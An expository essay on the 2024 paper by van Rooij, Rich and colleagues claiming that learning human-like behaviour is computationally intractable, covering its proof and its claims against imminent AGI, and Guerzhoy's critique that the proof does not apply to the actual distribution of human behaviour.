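# Patricia Rich and co-authors on what intractability implies for AGI claims and AI risk

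## The 2024 paper and its theorem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system with human-like or human-level cognition across all domains. Some AI companies have predicted that machine learning, the practice of fitting programs to data, will soon produce AGI. Van Rooij, Guest and four colleagues (2024) responded to that prediction in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They formulated the learning of human-like behaviour from examples as a computational problem and proved that this problem is intractable, meaning that it can be solved in principle but the resources required grow too fast to be practical as the problem gets larger. They concluded that claims of inevitable, near-term AGI are false and misleading. Critics of the paper think the proof does not support this conclusion.

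Iris van Rooij, the lead author, and Olivia Guest are cognitive scientists at Radboud University in Nijmegen. Federico Adolfi, also a cognitive scientist, works in Frankfurt and Bristol. Ronald de Haan (Amsterdam) and Antonina Kolokolova (Memorial University of Newfoundland) are theoretical computer scientists, and Patricia Rich is a philosopher at the University of Bayreuth. Rich had already worked on intractability with de Haan and van Rooij. In *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (2021), written with Todd Wareham, they modelled a task that cognitive scientists face, inferring from a system's behaviour which processes could have produced it, and proved versions of the task intractable or even uncomputable. The 2024 paper applies the same tools to the task of building a mind.

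*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* appeared as a preprint in August 2023. By the 23rd of that month, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023) had quoted its conclusion in a short note of the same title. Van Rooij and colleagues last edited the preprint on 20 June 2024, according to the paper's entry in SysCoI's online catalogue (2024). The journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* published the peer-reviewed version online on 27 September 2024 and included it in its December issue.

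AGI is half of the paper's subject. The authors also want cognitive science to return to an older use of AI, in which researchers borrow concepts and proofs from computer science to build theories of the mind. They call the opposing view "makeism", the belief that building cognition is enough to explain it and, for some people, also necessary. The paper has two "acts". In the first, which contains the theorem, they attack the assumption that anyone could build a mind in practice. In the second, they describe how computational theory can help psychology without anyone building one.

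### Tractable and intractable problems

The theorem relies on complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input, $n$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that a problem is usually considered feasible, or tractable, if some method solves it in a number of steps proportional to a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. This convention is generous, since $n^{100}$ is also a polynomial.

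Exponential growth is much faster than polynomial growth. The largest supercomputers perform about $10^{18}$ steps a second. At that speed, a method that needs $n^2$ steps handles an input of size 100 almost instantly, since it needs only 10,000 steps. A method that needs $2^n$ steps would take about 40,000 years. The same exponential method takes about a thousandth of a second at size 50, so a problem can be easy to solve for small inputs and impractical for inputs twice as large. Faster hardware helps very little. In the same 40,000 years, a machine a thousand times as fast could handle an input of size 110 instead of 100.

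Complexity theorists can rarely show directly that a problem has no polynomial method, so they compare problems instead. The class NP contains the problems for which an efficient program can check a proposed solution, whether or not one can find it. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a group of yes-or-no variables meets every logical constraint in a list. With 100 variables, checking one setting is quick, but there are $2^{100}$ settings. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so that an efficient method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, including satisfiability.

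NP-hardness is a worst-case result. It rules out a method that solves every instance of a problem efficiently, but it doesn't show which instances are hard. Many satisfiability problems with far more than 100 variables are easy.

### The problem AI-by-Learning

Dr. Ingenia, the paper's fictional engineer, wants to produce a human-like AI from data. The data are pairs $(s, b)$ of a situation $s$ and a behaviour $b$ that a human might show in it. Ingenia can draw as many pairs as time allows from a probability distribution $D$, called the situation-behaviour distribution. Situations and behaviours are represented as binary strings. Situations have length at most $n$, so $n$ measures how complicated they can get, and behaviours have a fixed length $m$.

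$B$ is the set of all behaviours the coding allows. $B_s$ is the subset that would count as human-like in situation $s$. If $s$ is a question in a conversation, $B$ contains everything someone could type in reply, most of it gibberish, and $B_s$ contains the replies a person might give.

AI-by-Learning is then the following problem. Given an integer $K$ and a way of sampling from $D$, find a program of length at most $K$ for an algorithm $A$ that, with probability at least $\delta(n)$, satisfies

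$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \;-\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \;\ge\; \epsilon(n).$$

The first term is the probability that $A$ responds in a human-like way to a situation drawn at random from $D_n$, the distribution for situations of size up to $n$. The fraction $|B_s|/|B|$ is the share of all behaviours that are human-like, which is how often blind guessing would succeed. The authors assume for simplicity that the number of human-like behaviours is fixed. The term $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which $A$ has to beat guessing. The search for $A$ only has to succeed with probability $\delta(n)$, because sampling is random and Ingenia may be unlucky. $K$ is the memory available to store the program. Ingenia can buy more memory, which gives a new instance of the problem with a larger $K$.

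The bar for the algorithm is very low. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, each 10 bits long, and four are human-like in any given situation. Guessing then succeeds 0.39% of the time. If the required margin is a tenth of a percentage point, an algorithm that gives a human-like response in 0.49% of situations passes, even though it fails in more than 99% of them. The margin and the success probability only have to be "non-negligible", which means at least $1/n^d$ for some constant $d$ once $n$ is large enough. With $d = 2$ and $n = 1{,}000$, one in a million is enough. The definition excludes quantities that shrink exponentially, like $1/2^n$, because no feasible number of repetitions could make up for them.

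Rich and her co-authors grant computationalism, the thesis that cognition is a form of computation, so they do not rely on any claim that machines cannot in principle do what minds do. They also assume that every candidate algorithm runs in polynomial time, so any difficulty lies in finding the algorithm rather than in running it.

Van Rooij and colleagues list five respects in which Ingenia is better off than a real engineer:

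- (a) Ingenia can sample randomly and without bias.
- (b) The data contain no noise, error or contamination.
- (c) Ingenia may use any method at all, including machine learning methods that nobody has invented yet.
- (d) Ingenia needs only a slight chance of producing an AI that matches human behaviour slightly better than guessing would.
- (e) An algorithm that meets this low bar is guaranteed to exist.

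Real training data come largely from the internet, stripped of context, and real engineers don't have guarantee (e). The authors infer that the real problem is at least as hard as Ingenia's. That inference also requires that the formal problem be no harder than the real one in any other respect, which critics deny.

### The proof

The Ingenia theorem is the statement that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The authors prove it by contradiction, with the help of a second problem that has nothing to do with cognition and that they themselves call "somewhat unnatural". Its name is Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is an integer $k$ and a way of sampling pairs $(x, y)$ from a distribution, where $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit. It comes with a promise that one of two cases holds:

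1. There is an efficient program $M$ of size at most $k$ that predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly: $\Pr[M(x) = y] = 1$.
2. Every program $M$ of size at most $k$ does essentially no better than a coin flip: $\Pr[M(x) = y] \le 1/2 + 1/2^{\,n^{1-\delta}}$, where $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1 (and has no connection with the $\delta(n)$ above).

The task is to decide which case holds. The extra term in case 2 is tiny for large inputs. With $\delta = 1/2$ and $n = 10{,}000$, it equals $1/2^{100}$. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a critique by a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, reprints the definition with $1/2^n$ in its place, which leaves the constant $\delta$ unused. Its objections do not depend on this slip.

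*NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that it is NP-hard to distinguish data that a short program fits perfectly from data on which all short programs, even ones with unlimited running time, do no better than chance. The theorem settled a question that had been open for some three decades. In the instances that Hirahara constructs, the data always fit a simple kind of rule, in which $y$ depends on whether a certain selection of the bits of $x$ contains an odd or an even number of ones. A selection that fits is easy to find by solving simultaneous equations, but it is hard to decide whether any rule that fits has a *short* program. A selection such as "every third bit" has a short description, while one without a pattern has to be listed bit by bit.

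The hardness here therefore depends on the size limit. In case 2, a program longer than $k$ may predict $y$ very well. The same goes for the limit $K$ in AI-by-Learning, since the proof sets $K$ equal to $k$. Hardness results exist without any limit on the size of the learned program, but as Hirahara notes, they rest on cryptographic assumptions, and there are known obstacles to proving NP-hardness in that setting.

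With Hirahara's theorem in hand, the argument of van Rooij and colleagues goes like this:

1. Suppose that some learning method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its samples to the learning method, as though each $x$ were a situation and each $y$ a human's behaviour. There are two possible behaviours and one of them is right, so guessing succeeds half the time.
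3. Run the learning method many times. Each run yields a candidate algorithm.
4. Test every candidate on fresh samples and keep the most accurate one.
5. If the best candidate beats guessing by a non-negligible margin, answer that case 1 holds. Otherwise answer that case 2 holds.

In case 1 a perfect program exists within the size limit, so by assumption each run has a non-negligible chance of finding something better than guessing. Repeating the runs makes at least one success very likely. If one run in a hundred succeeds, the probability that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. Testing the candidates also takes little computation. If a successful candidate is right 51% of the time, a million fresh samples are more than enough to distinguish it from a coin flip. In case 2 no program within the size limit beats guessing by more than the tiny extra term, so even the best candidate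 will look like a coin flip, whatever the learning method returns. The number of runs and tests stays polynomial, so an efficient learning method would give an efficient way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Therefore, if Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient solution, neither does AI-by-Learning.

In step 2, the samples come from whatever distribution the instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and the learning method has to handle it. Guerzhoy quotes the paper's appendix as requiring a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". The only restriction is that the distribution be polynomial-time-sampleable, meaning that an efficient program can draw examples from it. The examples need not have anything to do with humans. The proof depends on this generality, and the main dispute over the paper is whether a problem this general is still about human behaviour.

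Calling NP-hard problems intractable also rests on an assumption, because nobody has proved that they lack efficient methods. The University of Illinois' spring 2026 teaching notes, *Intractable problems*, state the position conditionally, saying that if any of these problems are intractable, then certain specific ones are. The assumption is usually stated as P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The Ingenia theorem depends on a slightly stronger version, because both Hirahara's proof and the procedure above use random choices. This version says that NP does not lie within BPP, the class of problems that an efficient program can solve with a small probability of error using random choices. Most complexity theorists believe this, and as of December 2026 no one has refuted it. If it is true, no polynomial-time method solves AI-by-Learning for every polynomial-time-sampleable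 distribution and every size limit.

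## The authors' case that claims of imminent AGI are unfounded

The first step from the Ingenia theorem to a conclusion about AGI is to separate what is possible in principle from what people can do in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a program with human-like behaviour exists, but they deny that its existence is any evidence that engineers can find it. Similarly, one combination is certain to open a lock with 40 dials, each numbered 0 to 9, but a machine that tried $10^{18}$ combinations a second would need about 300 trillion years to go through them all.

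The authors think AI researchers have overlooked this difference since the field began. They quote Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who said in 1957 that machines that think already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The authors believe today's companies are repeating Simon's inference with newer technology.

### The argument against inevitability

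The authors describe building AGI as a search through a space of possible programs. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice is claiming, at least, to have a tractable procedure that provably finds the object if it exists. Anyone who calls AGI inevitable would therefore have to show that such a procedure can exist and that they have it. According to the Ingenia theorem, no such procedure can exist. Van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that the claim of a fast track to inevitable AGI is a logical contradiction.

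Some public statements do sound like the claim that Rich and co-authors attack. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) complain that technology executives, futurists and investors describe AGI as if it were inevitable. They quote Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, who said in January 2025 that "AGI is coming very, very soon".

Other statements are forecasts. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, cites a news story in which Google DeepMind's chief executive expects AI that can match humans at any task within five to ten years. A forecaster can think this likely without a procedure that is guaranteed to work. For example, deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-hard, so under the usual assumptions no efficient method finds a short proof whenever one exists. Mathematicians still regularly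 prove theorems. Someone who predicted in 1990 that Fermat's Last Theorem would be proved within ten years would have been right, because Andrew Wiles completed his proof in 1994. Making that prediction reasonably required only good reasons to think that this particular search was going well.

Refuting inevitability therefore does not refute the forecast. The authors also claim that any system built in the short run, "say, within the next few decades or so", is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. This stronger claim would refute the forecast, but it requires the theorem to apply to the actual distribution of human behaviour, and Guerzhoy attacks the argument on that point.

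### Decoys

The authors' stronger claim is that existing AI systems do not capture the distribution of human behaviour even approximately, and that the same will hold for every system built in the next few decades. They reason that every existing system came from a procedure that finished, either because the procedure was tractable or because developers cut short one that would have run for an unfeasible time. By the theorem, neither kind of procedure solves AI-by-Learning. The authors call such systems decoys because the systems look human-like without capturing human cognition.

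The authors recognise that this conflicts with most people's experience of AI, and they explain the conflict by arguing that the tests are too lenient. Developers measure success with one metric on one dataset, then treat "better than the previous best" as if it meant "accurate". The choice of metric can also make new abilities seem to appear suddenly, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that the authors cite. Suppose a model must produce five-digit answers, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%. If a tester counts only completely correct answers, and errors on different digits are independent, the score jumps from 3% to 59%.

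The authors predict from the theorem that rigorous and unbiased testing will show that AI systems behave in qualitatively different ways from humans and that their errors do not stay small. They cite as examples studies in which systems that seemed human-like at recognising speech or understanding language failed more demanding tests. They expect this cycle of claims and debunking to continue until the field accepts that AI-by-Learning is intractable.

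It is hard to say what would count against this prediction. The authors write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough, which allows them to blame the test whenever a system passes. The theorem doesn't help settle individual cases, because it describes how difficulty grows with the complexity of situations and doesn't give a size at which a system must start to fail.

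They also write that AI will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". This is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because such a system could still be right in almost all situations. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, situations of length 100, so a system that failed in one out of every million would still be wrong in about $10^{24}$ of them.

But the authors go well beyond claiming a small error rate. They say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's own standard, which is only to beat blind guessing slightly. Taken literally, this is hard to believe of a chatbot. Guessing almost never produces a sensible reply, so a chatbot that gave a human-like reply to one question in a hundred would do far better. The claim is more plausible if it means that the advantage over guessing would disappear as situations became more complex. The authors put it that way in their introduction,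 where they say that performance "cannot scale up". On that reading, good performance today is compatible with the theorem, and the dispute is about how complex situations in ordinary human life are.

### Building a mind piece by piece

The authors have two replies to an engineer who accepts all this but proposes the more modest plan of building language, perception and reasoning separately and then combining them.

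Language and reasoning are demanding capacities. They can draw on anything a person knows, so the range of situations they have to handle is unbounded in principle. A chess program, by contrast, works in a fixed problem space, with one board and a small set of rules. A person who plays chess can also work out why the opponent has angrily left the room, and years later use the episode in a novel. The authors conclude that their result applies to each of these capacities as well as to the mind as a whole, but not to narrow systems like the chess program.

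The other reply is a proof by contradiction. If engineers could tractably build approximate models of all the parts and tractably put them together, they would have a tractable procedure for modelling all of cognition, which the theorem rules out. So if building the parts is tractable, assembling them must be intractable.

This reasoning is sound, but it adds little to the theorem, which already allowed Dr. Ingenia to use any method, including building in pieces. The piecemeal plan contradicts the theorem only if the theorem covers the human mind, and in that case the theorem already covers the plan.

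### Impossible, infeasible, not inevitable, not imminent

Public discussion of the paper often runs together four different claims:

- AGI is impossible. No machine could have human-level cognition, whatever its resources.
- AGI is infeasible. A suitable program exists, but nobody can find it with realistic resources.
- AGI is not inevitable. It may never arrive.
- AGI is not imminent. It will not arrive within the next few years or decades.

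If AGI is impossible, then it is also infeasible, and if it is infeasible, then it is neither inevitable nor imminent. Inevitability and imminence do not imply each other. Most people would call rain tomorrow imminent if it were 90% likely, even though it would not be inevitable. The death of the sun is inevitable but billions of years away.

The philosopher Barry Smith defends the first claim. On a University at Buffalo news page about his book with Jobst Landgrebe, he says that AGI lies beyond what a machine can achieve "even in principle". He and Landgrebe base this on the mathematics of complex systems, and they think that engineers cannot even build a machine to rival a crow. Rich and her co-authors grant computationalism and do not make the first claim. They argue for the second and derive the others from it. In their most careful sentence, which covers the third and fourth together,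 they say that claims of the "inevitability" of AGI "within the foreseeable future" are false and misleading.

Radboud University's press release of September 2024, which ScienceBlog reprinted as *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, is less careful than the paper. In it, van Rooij says that creating AGI with human-level cognition is "impossible". Her next remarks show that she means infeasible, since she answers the view that AGI is possible in principle by saying that "principle isn't enough to make it actually doable". She also calls the pursuit of AGI "a fool's errand". Guest says in the release that there will never be enough computing power to create AGI using machine learning, because humanity would run out of natural resources long before coming close.

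"Never" is stronger than anything in the paper's sentence about the next few decades, although it fits the authors' view that the task is infeasible. News outlets dropped the remaining qualifications. ScienceBlog used "ever" in its headline, and the Dutch trade publication Computable (2024) reported the story as a claim that AI will never be smarter than humans. The paper does not prove this. Its theorem is about resembling humans, and a machine could be better than people at many things without behaving like them.

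### Marketing, ideology and the harm to cognitive science

The authors also explain why claims of imminent AGI are so common. They list several meanings of the term "AI", two of which have little to do with science. In "AI-as-marketing", the label helps to sell technologies and attract funding. "AI-as-ideology" is the idea that artificial systems can replace humans. They add that some people think it desirable to replace humans, particularly women, and they cite other scholars who connect AI with capitalist, authoritarian and white supremacist goals. They say that large technology companies now dominate the public story about AI, which focuses on technical progress and impressive products and leaves little room for AI as a source of theories about the mind.

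The theorem neither implies any of this nor depends on it. Companies that profit from predictions of AGI have a motive to exaggerate. That is a good reason to examine their claims, but it is not evidence about how difficult AGI is to build.

The authors worry most about harm to their own field. Psychologists have begun to treat AI systems as candidate models of human cognition, and some have proposed using them in place of human participants in experiments. The authors say this confuses map and territory, "and with a poor map at that". If the systems are decoys, researchers who study them to learn about people will get a distorted picture. The authors also object to proposals to replace workers with AI. In their view, such replacement only seems to work because many badly paid and badly treated people do hidden labour behind the systems.

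### The authors' position in 2026

Van Rooij and Guest returned to these themes in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or theories, and against trying to automate cognitive science.

The argument that AI systems are not theories depends least on the theorem. People used tables to predict the tides long before they could explain them by the pull of the moon. Similarly, a system that predicted human behaviour would not thereby explain it. Different mechanisms can produce the same output, as digital and analogue clocks do when they show the same time. This objection would hold even if engineers could build a perfect imitation of a person, so it would still apply if the theorem's critics were right.

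In the article, Van Rooij and Guest restate the 2024 conclusion about AGI more colourfully, writing that the sun will die out sooner than anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The theorem alone cannot support that timescale, because under the standard assumptions it excludes only polynomial-time methods. A search that takes $2^n$ steps, on a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second, would outlast the sun's remaining five billion years or so once $n$ reached about 117. A method that takes $1.02^n$ steps is not polynomial either, but at $n = 1{,}000$ it needs only about 400 million steps, which an ordinary computer performs in about a second. To compare AGI with the death of the sun, one would have to know the actual growth rate and problem size.

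Elsewhere, van Rooij and Guest made their claims more cautious before publication. In the preprint, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way. In the journal version, they wrote that AI systems "cannot realistically" do so in any reliable, domain-general way. They also wrote in the preprint that machine learning will not produce a tractable account of general capacities such as reasoning, but in the published article they wrote only that there is "no good reason to believe" that it will. In a footnote to the preprint, they conceded that AI may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks". Radboud University's publicity again went further than the article. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained" to reach human-level cognition,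 and that companies will not even get close.

Rich did not write the 2026 follow-up article, but in it van Rooij and Guest cite her earlier work *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* for the claim that nobody can automate the generation of theories about the mind. Neither press release quotes her, and she does not appear to have made any public statement of her own about AGI, so the joint 2024 paper is the best evidence of her view.

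By September 2026 some industry leaders had moved from predicting AGI to announcing it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast on 25 July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). The singularity usually means a point at which technological progress becomes too fast for humans to follow or control. The technology critic Dwayne Monroe (2026) reports in *The AGI Inquisition* that after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, both Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that the age of AGI had begun. Monroe treats these statements as marketing, much as the 2024 paper would. Some academics still doubt that AGI is near. In November, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) called claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*.

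Van Rooij published a blog post on 12 September, *Computational complexity for hype immunity* (2026), which explains concepts from complexity theory to help readers resist exaggerated claims about AI. One of these concepts, fixed-parameter tractability, bears on her own theorem. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in a time that grows explosively only in some quantity $k$, which may stay small, and polynomially in the size of the input. For example, a method that takes $2^k n^2$ steps needs about a billion steps when $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$. Some NP-hard problems are tractable in this sense. To show that a task is hopeless in practice, one therefore has to show both that it is NP-hard and that the cases that matter have no such helpful structure.

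The authors' argument about inevitability does not address the announcements that AGI has already arrived. The authors would have to reply that GPT-6 Astra is a decoy, and whether that reply succeeds depends partly on how the people making the announcements define AGI. OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender quote, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A decoy in the authors' sense could meet that definition, because the definition does not require a system to do the work the way a human would.

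## The case that the theorem does not support the conclusion

Guerzhoy thinks the proof establishes a different theorem from the one van Rooij and colleagues need. He posted his critique in November 2024, two months after their paper came out, and later revised it. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published their paper, published the critique in 2026 as *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*.

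### Two meanings of D

The objection concerns the distribution $D$. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, they say that $D$ describes how humans behave and that the cognition of one person, or of a finite group of people, generates it. In the proof, however, $D$ is whatever distribution an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies.

Let $M$ stand for any efficient learning method. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, the proof establishes the first of these statements, while the conclusion about AGI needs the second:

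1. For every $M$, there is some polynomial-time-sampleable distribution on which $M$ fails.
2. Every $M$ fails on the distribution of human behaviour.

The first statement doesn't imply the second, because a method that learned human behaviour perfectly and failed at everything else would be compatible with the first. Guerzhoy thinks that any method for learning human behaviour, if one exists, is probably like this.

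He therefore says the authors must choose what $D$ means. If $D$ can be any efficiently sampleable distribution, the proof works, but "AI-by-Learning" is a misleading name for the general problem of learning a function from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are not learnable. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, the complexity theorist Fortnow (2026) recalls that Valiant and Michael Kearns also showed that a general method for learning logical circuits would break cryptography. If $D$ is instead the distribution of human behaviour, the name fits, but nobody has shown that a solution to AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

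The same gap undermines the inference by Rich and co-authors that real engineers face a problem at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's. Real engineers need a method that works for only one distribution, while Ingenia's must work for every efficiently sampleable distribution. The formal problem is easier than the real one in five respects but much harder in this one, so its difficulty is not a lower bound on the difficulty of anything engineers do.

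### ImageNet, and bright and dark images

To show that something has gone wrong, Guerzhoy applies the argument to a task that machines can already do. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs, and the standard task is to sort them into a thousand categories. Nothing in the proof depends on what the strings stand for, so if photographs replace situations and correct labels replace human behaviour, the same steps would "prove" that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. Yet neural networks have done it well since 2012, when the best-known network picked the right label more than half the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

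Rich and co-authors could reply that ImageNet pictures have a limited size, whereas their theorem is about what happens as inputs grow. That reply does not work for the simpler task of telling bright images from dark ones. A program can average the brightness of the pixels and compare the result with a threshold estimated from a few labelled examples. This remains easy however large the images become. If the argument about human behaviour were valid, the parallel argument would show that this trivial task is intractable too.

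Rich and co-authors also can't set these tasks aside as too narrow. They say that their result applies only to domain-general capacities, but the proof doesn't use generality, and the only two behaviours in it are 0 and 1. They also require that Ingenia's programming language be able to express at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or similar devices. Many image classifiers are feedforward neural networks, so this requirement doesn't exclude them either.

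### Hard problems with easy cases

Satisfiability, or SAT, shows that a problem can be hard in general without every special case being hard. The task is to make each variable true or false so that every constraint is met, where a constraint has the form "at least one of these must hold". The problem is easy when each constraint mentions only two variables, a case called 2-SAT. If the constraint is "$x$ or $y$" and $x$ is false, then $y$ must be true, which may force the value of another variable. A program can follow these chains and quickly find either a solution or a contradiction. With three variables in a constraint, making $x$ false still leaves a choice between $y$ and $z$, and these choices multiply across constraints.

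A hard problem can contain a large family of easy cases, as SAT, which is NP-complete, contains 2-SAT, which can be solved in polynomial time. Proving that a special case is hard requires showing that hard instances can be rewritten as instances of it. For human behaviour, this would mean showing that the strange distributions of Perfect-vs-Chance can be rewritten as distributions of things that people do.

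*Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, makes the same distinction with jigsaw puzzles. A puzzle with an obvious pattern may be easy, while one with a missing or misleading pattern may require a painstaking search through the pieces.

In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-complete (NP-hard, and also in NP) to decide whether a neural network with two hidden units and one output unit can classify a given set of examples correctly. Engineers have since trained networks with billions of adjustable weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains that the theorem is a worst-case statement and does not make every practical training problem hard. It also supports van Rooij and her co-authors on one point, which is that the existence of suitable weights gives no general reason to expect that a training method will find them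 with realistic resources. Hardness theorems are a good answer to someone who infers that engineers will find a program merely because it exists, but a poor basis for predicting that engineers will fail in a particular case.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy describes several obstacles to repairing the proof, but doesn't say whether anyone could repair it. One obstacle is that nobody has a mathematical definition of "human-like". A reduction to a problem about human behaviour needs a precise description of that behaviour, and the authors describe it only informally.

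Human behaviour is varied, but it has too much structure to be treated as almost arbitrary. Photographs of natural scenes have a hierarchical structure that random patterns of pixels lack, and a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess. We can therefore rule out a great many distributions before seeing any data.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some solutions over others. To see why this matters, suppose the inputs are strings of three bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has the labels for seven of the eight inputs. Two functions fit these data, and they disagree about the eighth input. If both are equally likely, no learner can beat a coin flip on that input. The No Free Lunch theorems generalise this by showing that, averaged over all possible functions, no learning method is better than any other.

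On structured problems, some methods are much better than others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, are built to detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image, and researchers think this is why they learn so readily from natural images. A method suited to the structure of human behaviour might similarly learn it even if a blind search would be hopeless.

The n-gram model, a simple language model with no such help, predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-word sequences, and each additional word multiplies the number by 50,000. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, suggests that van Rooij and colleagues implicitly assume that modern language models also need exponentially many examples. Whether they do depends on how well they generalise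 from word sequences in their training data to new ones, which the Ingenia theorem can't settle for human language in particular.

Also, no one could prove NP-hardness for human behaviour as a single, fixed distribution unless P = NP. The authors assume that a program with human-like behaviour exists. If the memory limit leaves room for that program, a learning method that ignores its data and prints the program would work, and would take the same short time however complex the situations become. Nobody knows how to write this method, but a problem counts as tractable if an efficient method exists, whether or not anyone knows it. A theorem about people would have to cover a whole class of distributions, such as the behaviour of all the people who could have existed, and show that no single method works for the class.

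Guerzhoy argues that nobody has proved it mathematically impossible for researchers to discover an inductive bias suited to AGI, though he allows that they may never discover one. He does not claim that AGI is possible, and he agrees with the authors that nobody has proved it inevitable.

### The pen-and-paper defence

Van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a formal reply to Guerzhoy, so the best defence has to come from their paper and the replies he anticipates.

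One such reply is that $D$ is not arbitrary, because the authors restrict it to distributions that an efficient program can sample. If human cognition is an efficient computation, human behaviour belongs to this class. But the class also includes easily learned cases, such as labels for bright and dark images, so belonging to it doesn't make human behaviour hard to learn. In the taxonomy, Guerzhoy says the authors proved only that some efficiently sampleable functions are not learnable.

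A better defence would be to show that human behaviour includes the hard instances. Van Rooij and colleagues note that researchers generally assume human cognition to be Turing-complete, meaning that people can in principle compute any computable function with pen and paper. They mention this to justify an assumption about Ingenia's programming language, but it could also support this defence. For a hard instance of Perfect-vs-Chance in which a rule determines $y$ from $x$, one could give someone written instructions for applying the rule, show them many values of $x$, and record their answers. The resulting pairs would be both a hard instance and a record of human behaviour.

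Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory, so they would have to write down intermediate steps. If the data include those steps, learning may become much easier, just as long multiplication is easier to learn from worked examples than from a list of products. If the data leave the steps out, the task may be impossible for uninteresting reasons. His example is a person who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key used only once. No learning method can predict the encrypted messages without the key, but nobody would consider this a limitation of AI.

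Guerzhoy also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, and suggests that they may mostly carry out known ones or close variants. If the training data contained computer code for every algorithm that people use, the learning problem would very likely be tractable. He concedes that no such code exists for human behaviour in general. But he argues that anyone who defends the proof by pointing to an unlearnable part of human behaviour has to explain why that part is interesting in itself.

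Other people would fail at such tasks too. If a woman secretly follows a complicated rule and a colleague sees only the inputs and her answers, he cannot continue the series, but no one would conclude that he is not human-like. If the situation includes the instructions, he can follow them, but so can a computer program, and a single program can follow the instructions for any rule.

The defence faces a further problem because the theorem requires only a small advantage over guessing across all situations. Suppose that 1% of situations are greetings, and that a learning method finds an algorithm that answers greetings properly and guesses blindly in the other 99%. The algorithm beats guessing by almost a full percentage point, which is enough. To show that human behaviour as a whole is unlearnable in the theorem's sense, one would therefore have to show that the learnable share of it shrinks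 almost to nothing as situations become more complex, not just that some of the tasks people do are hard.

A system can also imitate a process without learning how it works. Fortnow considers a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from pure chance. He proves that a model from a broad class meant to represent modern neural networks, if it learns the generator's output as well as possible, will treat that output as almost completely random. The model does not learn how the generator works, yet no efficient test can tell their outputs apart. If some human behaviour is unpredictable in this way, a system could imitate it convincingly and still be what van Rooij and her co-authors call a decoy.

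### The objection from evolution

Human minds exist, and most scientists think a natural process produced them. If producing such a mind is intractable, it is hard to see how evolution produced one.

In the taxonomy, Guerzhoy poses a dilemma for anyone who believes both that human minds have a purely physical origin and that producing human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. They must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. The second option is not contradictory, because however rare such events are, only a planet where one happened would have anyone to wonder about it. Guerzhoy would still rather doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such an improbable event.

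Before the theorem, Rich had written about evolution and intractability with Mark Blokpoel, de Haan and van Rooij in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020). Cognitive scientists sometimes explain how people cope with intractable problems by saying that evolution gave them suitable shortcuts. The four argued that this only moves the difficulty, because finding the right shortcuts may itself be intractable. In answer to the objection, their argument suggests that the existence of human minds does not show that evolution had an efficient general method for producing minds to a specification.

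That answer protects the theorem, which is about matching a given set of behaviours. Dr. Ingenia has to do this, but evolution did not. Humans are what it happened to produce, so its success is not a counterexample.

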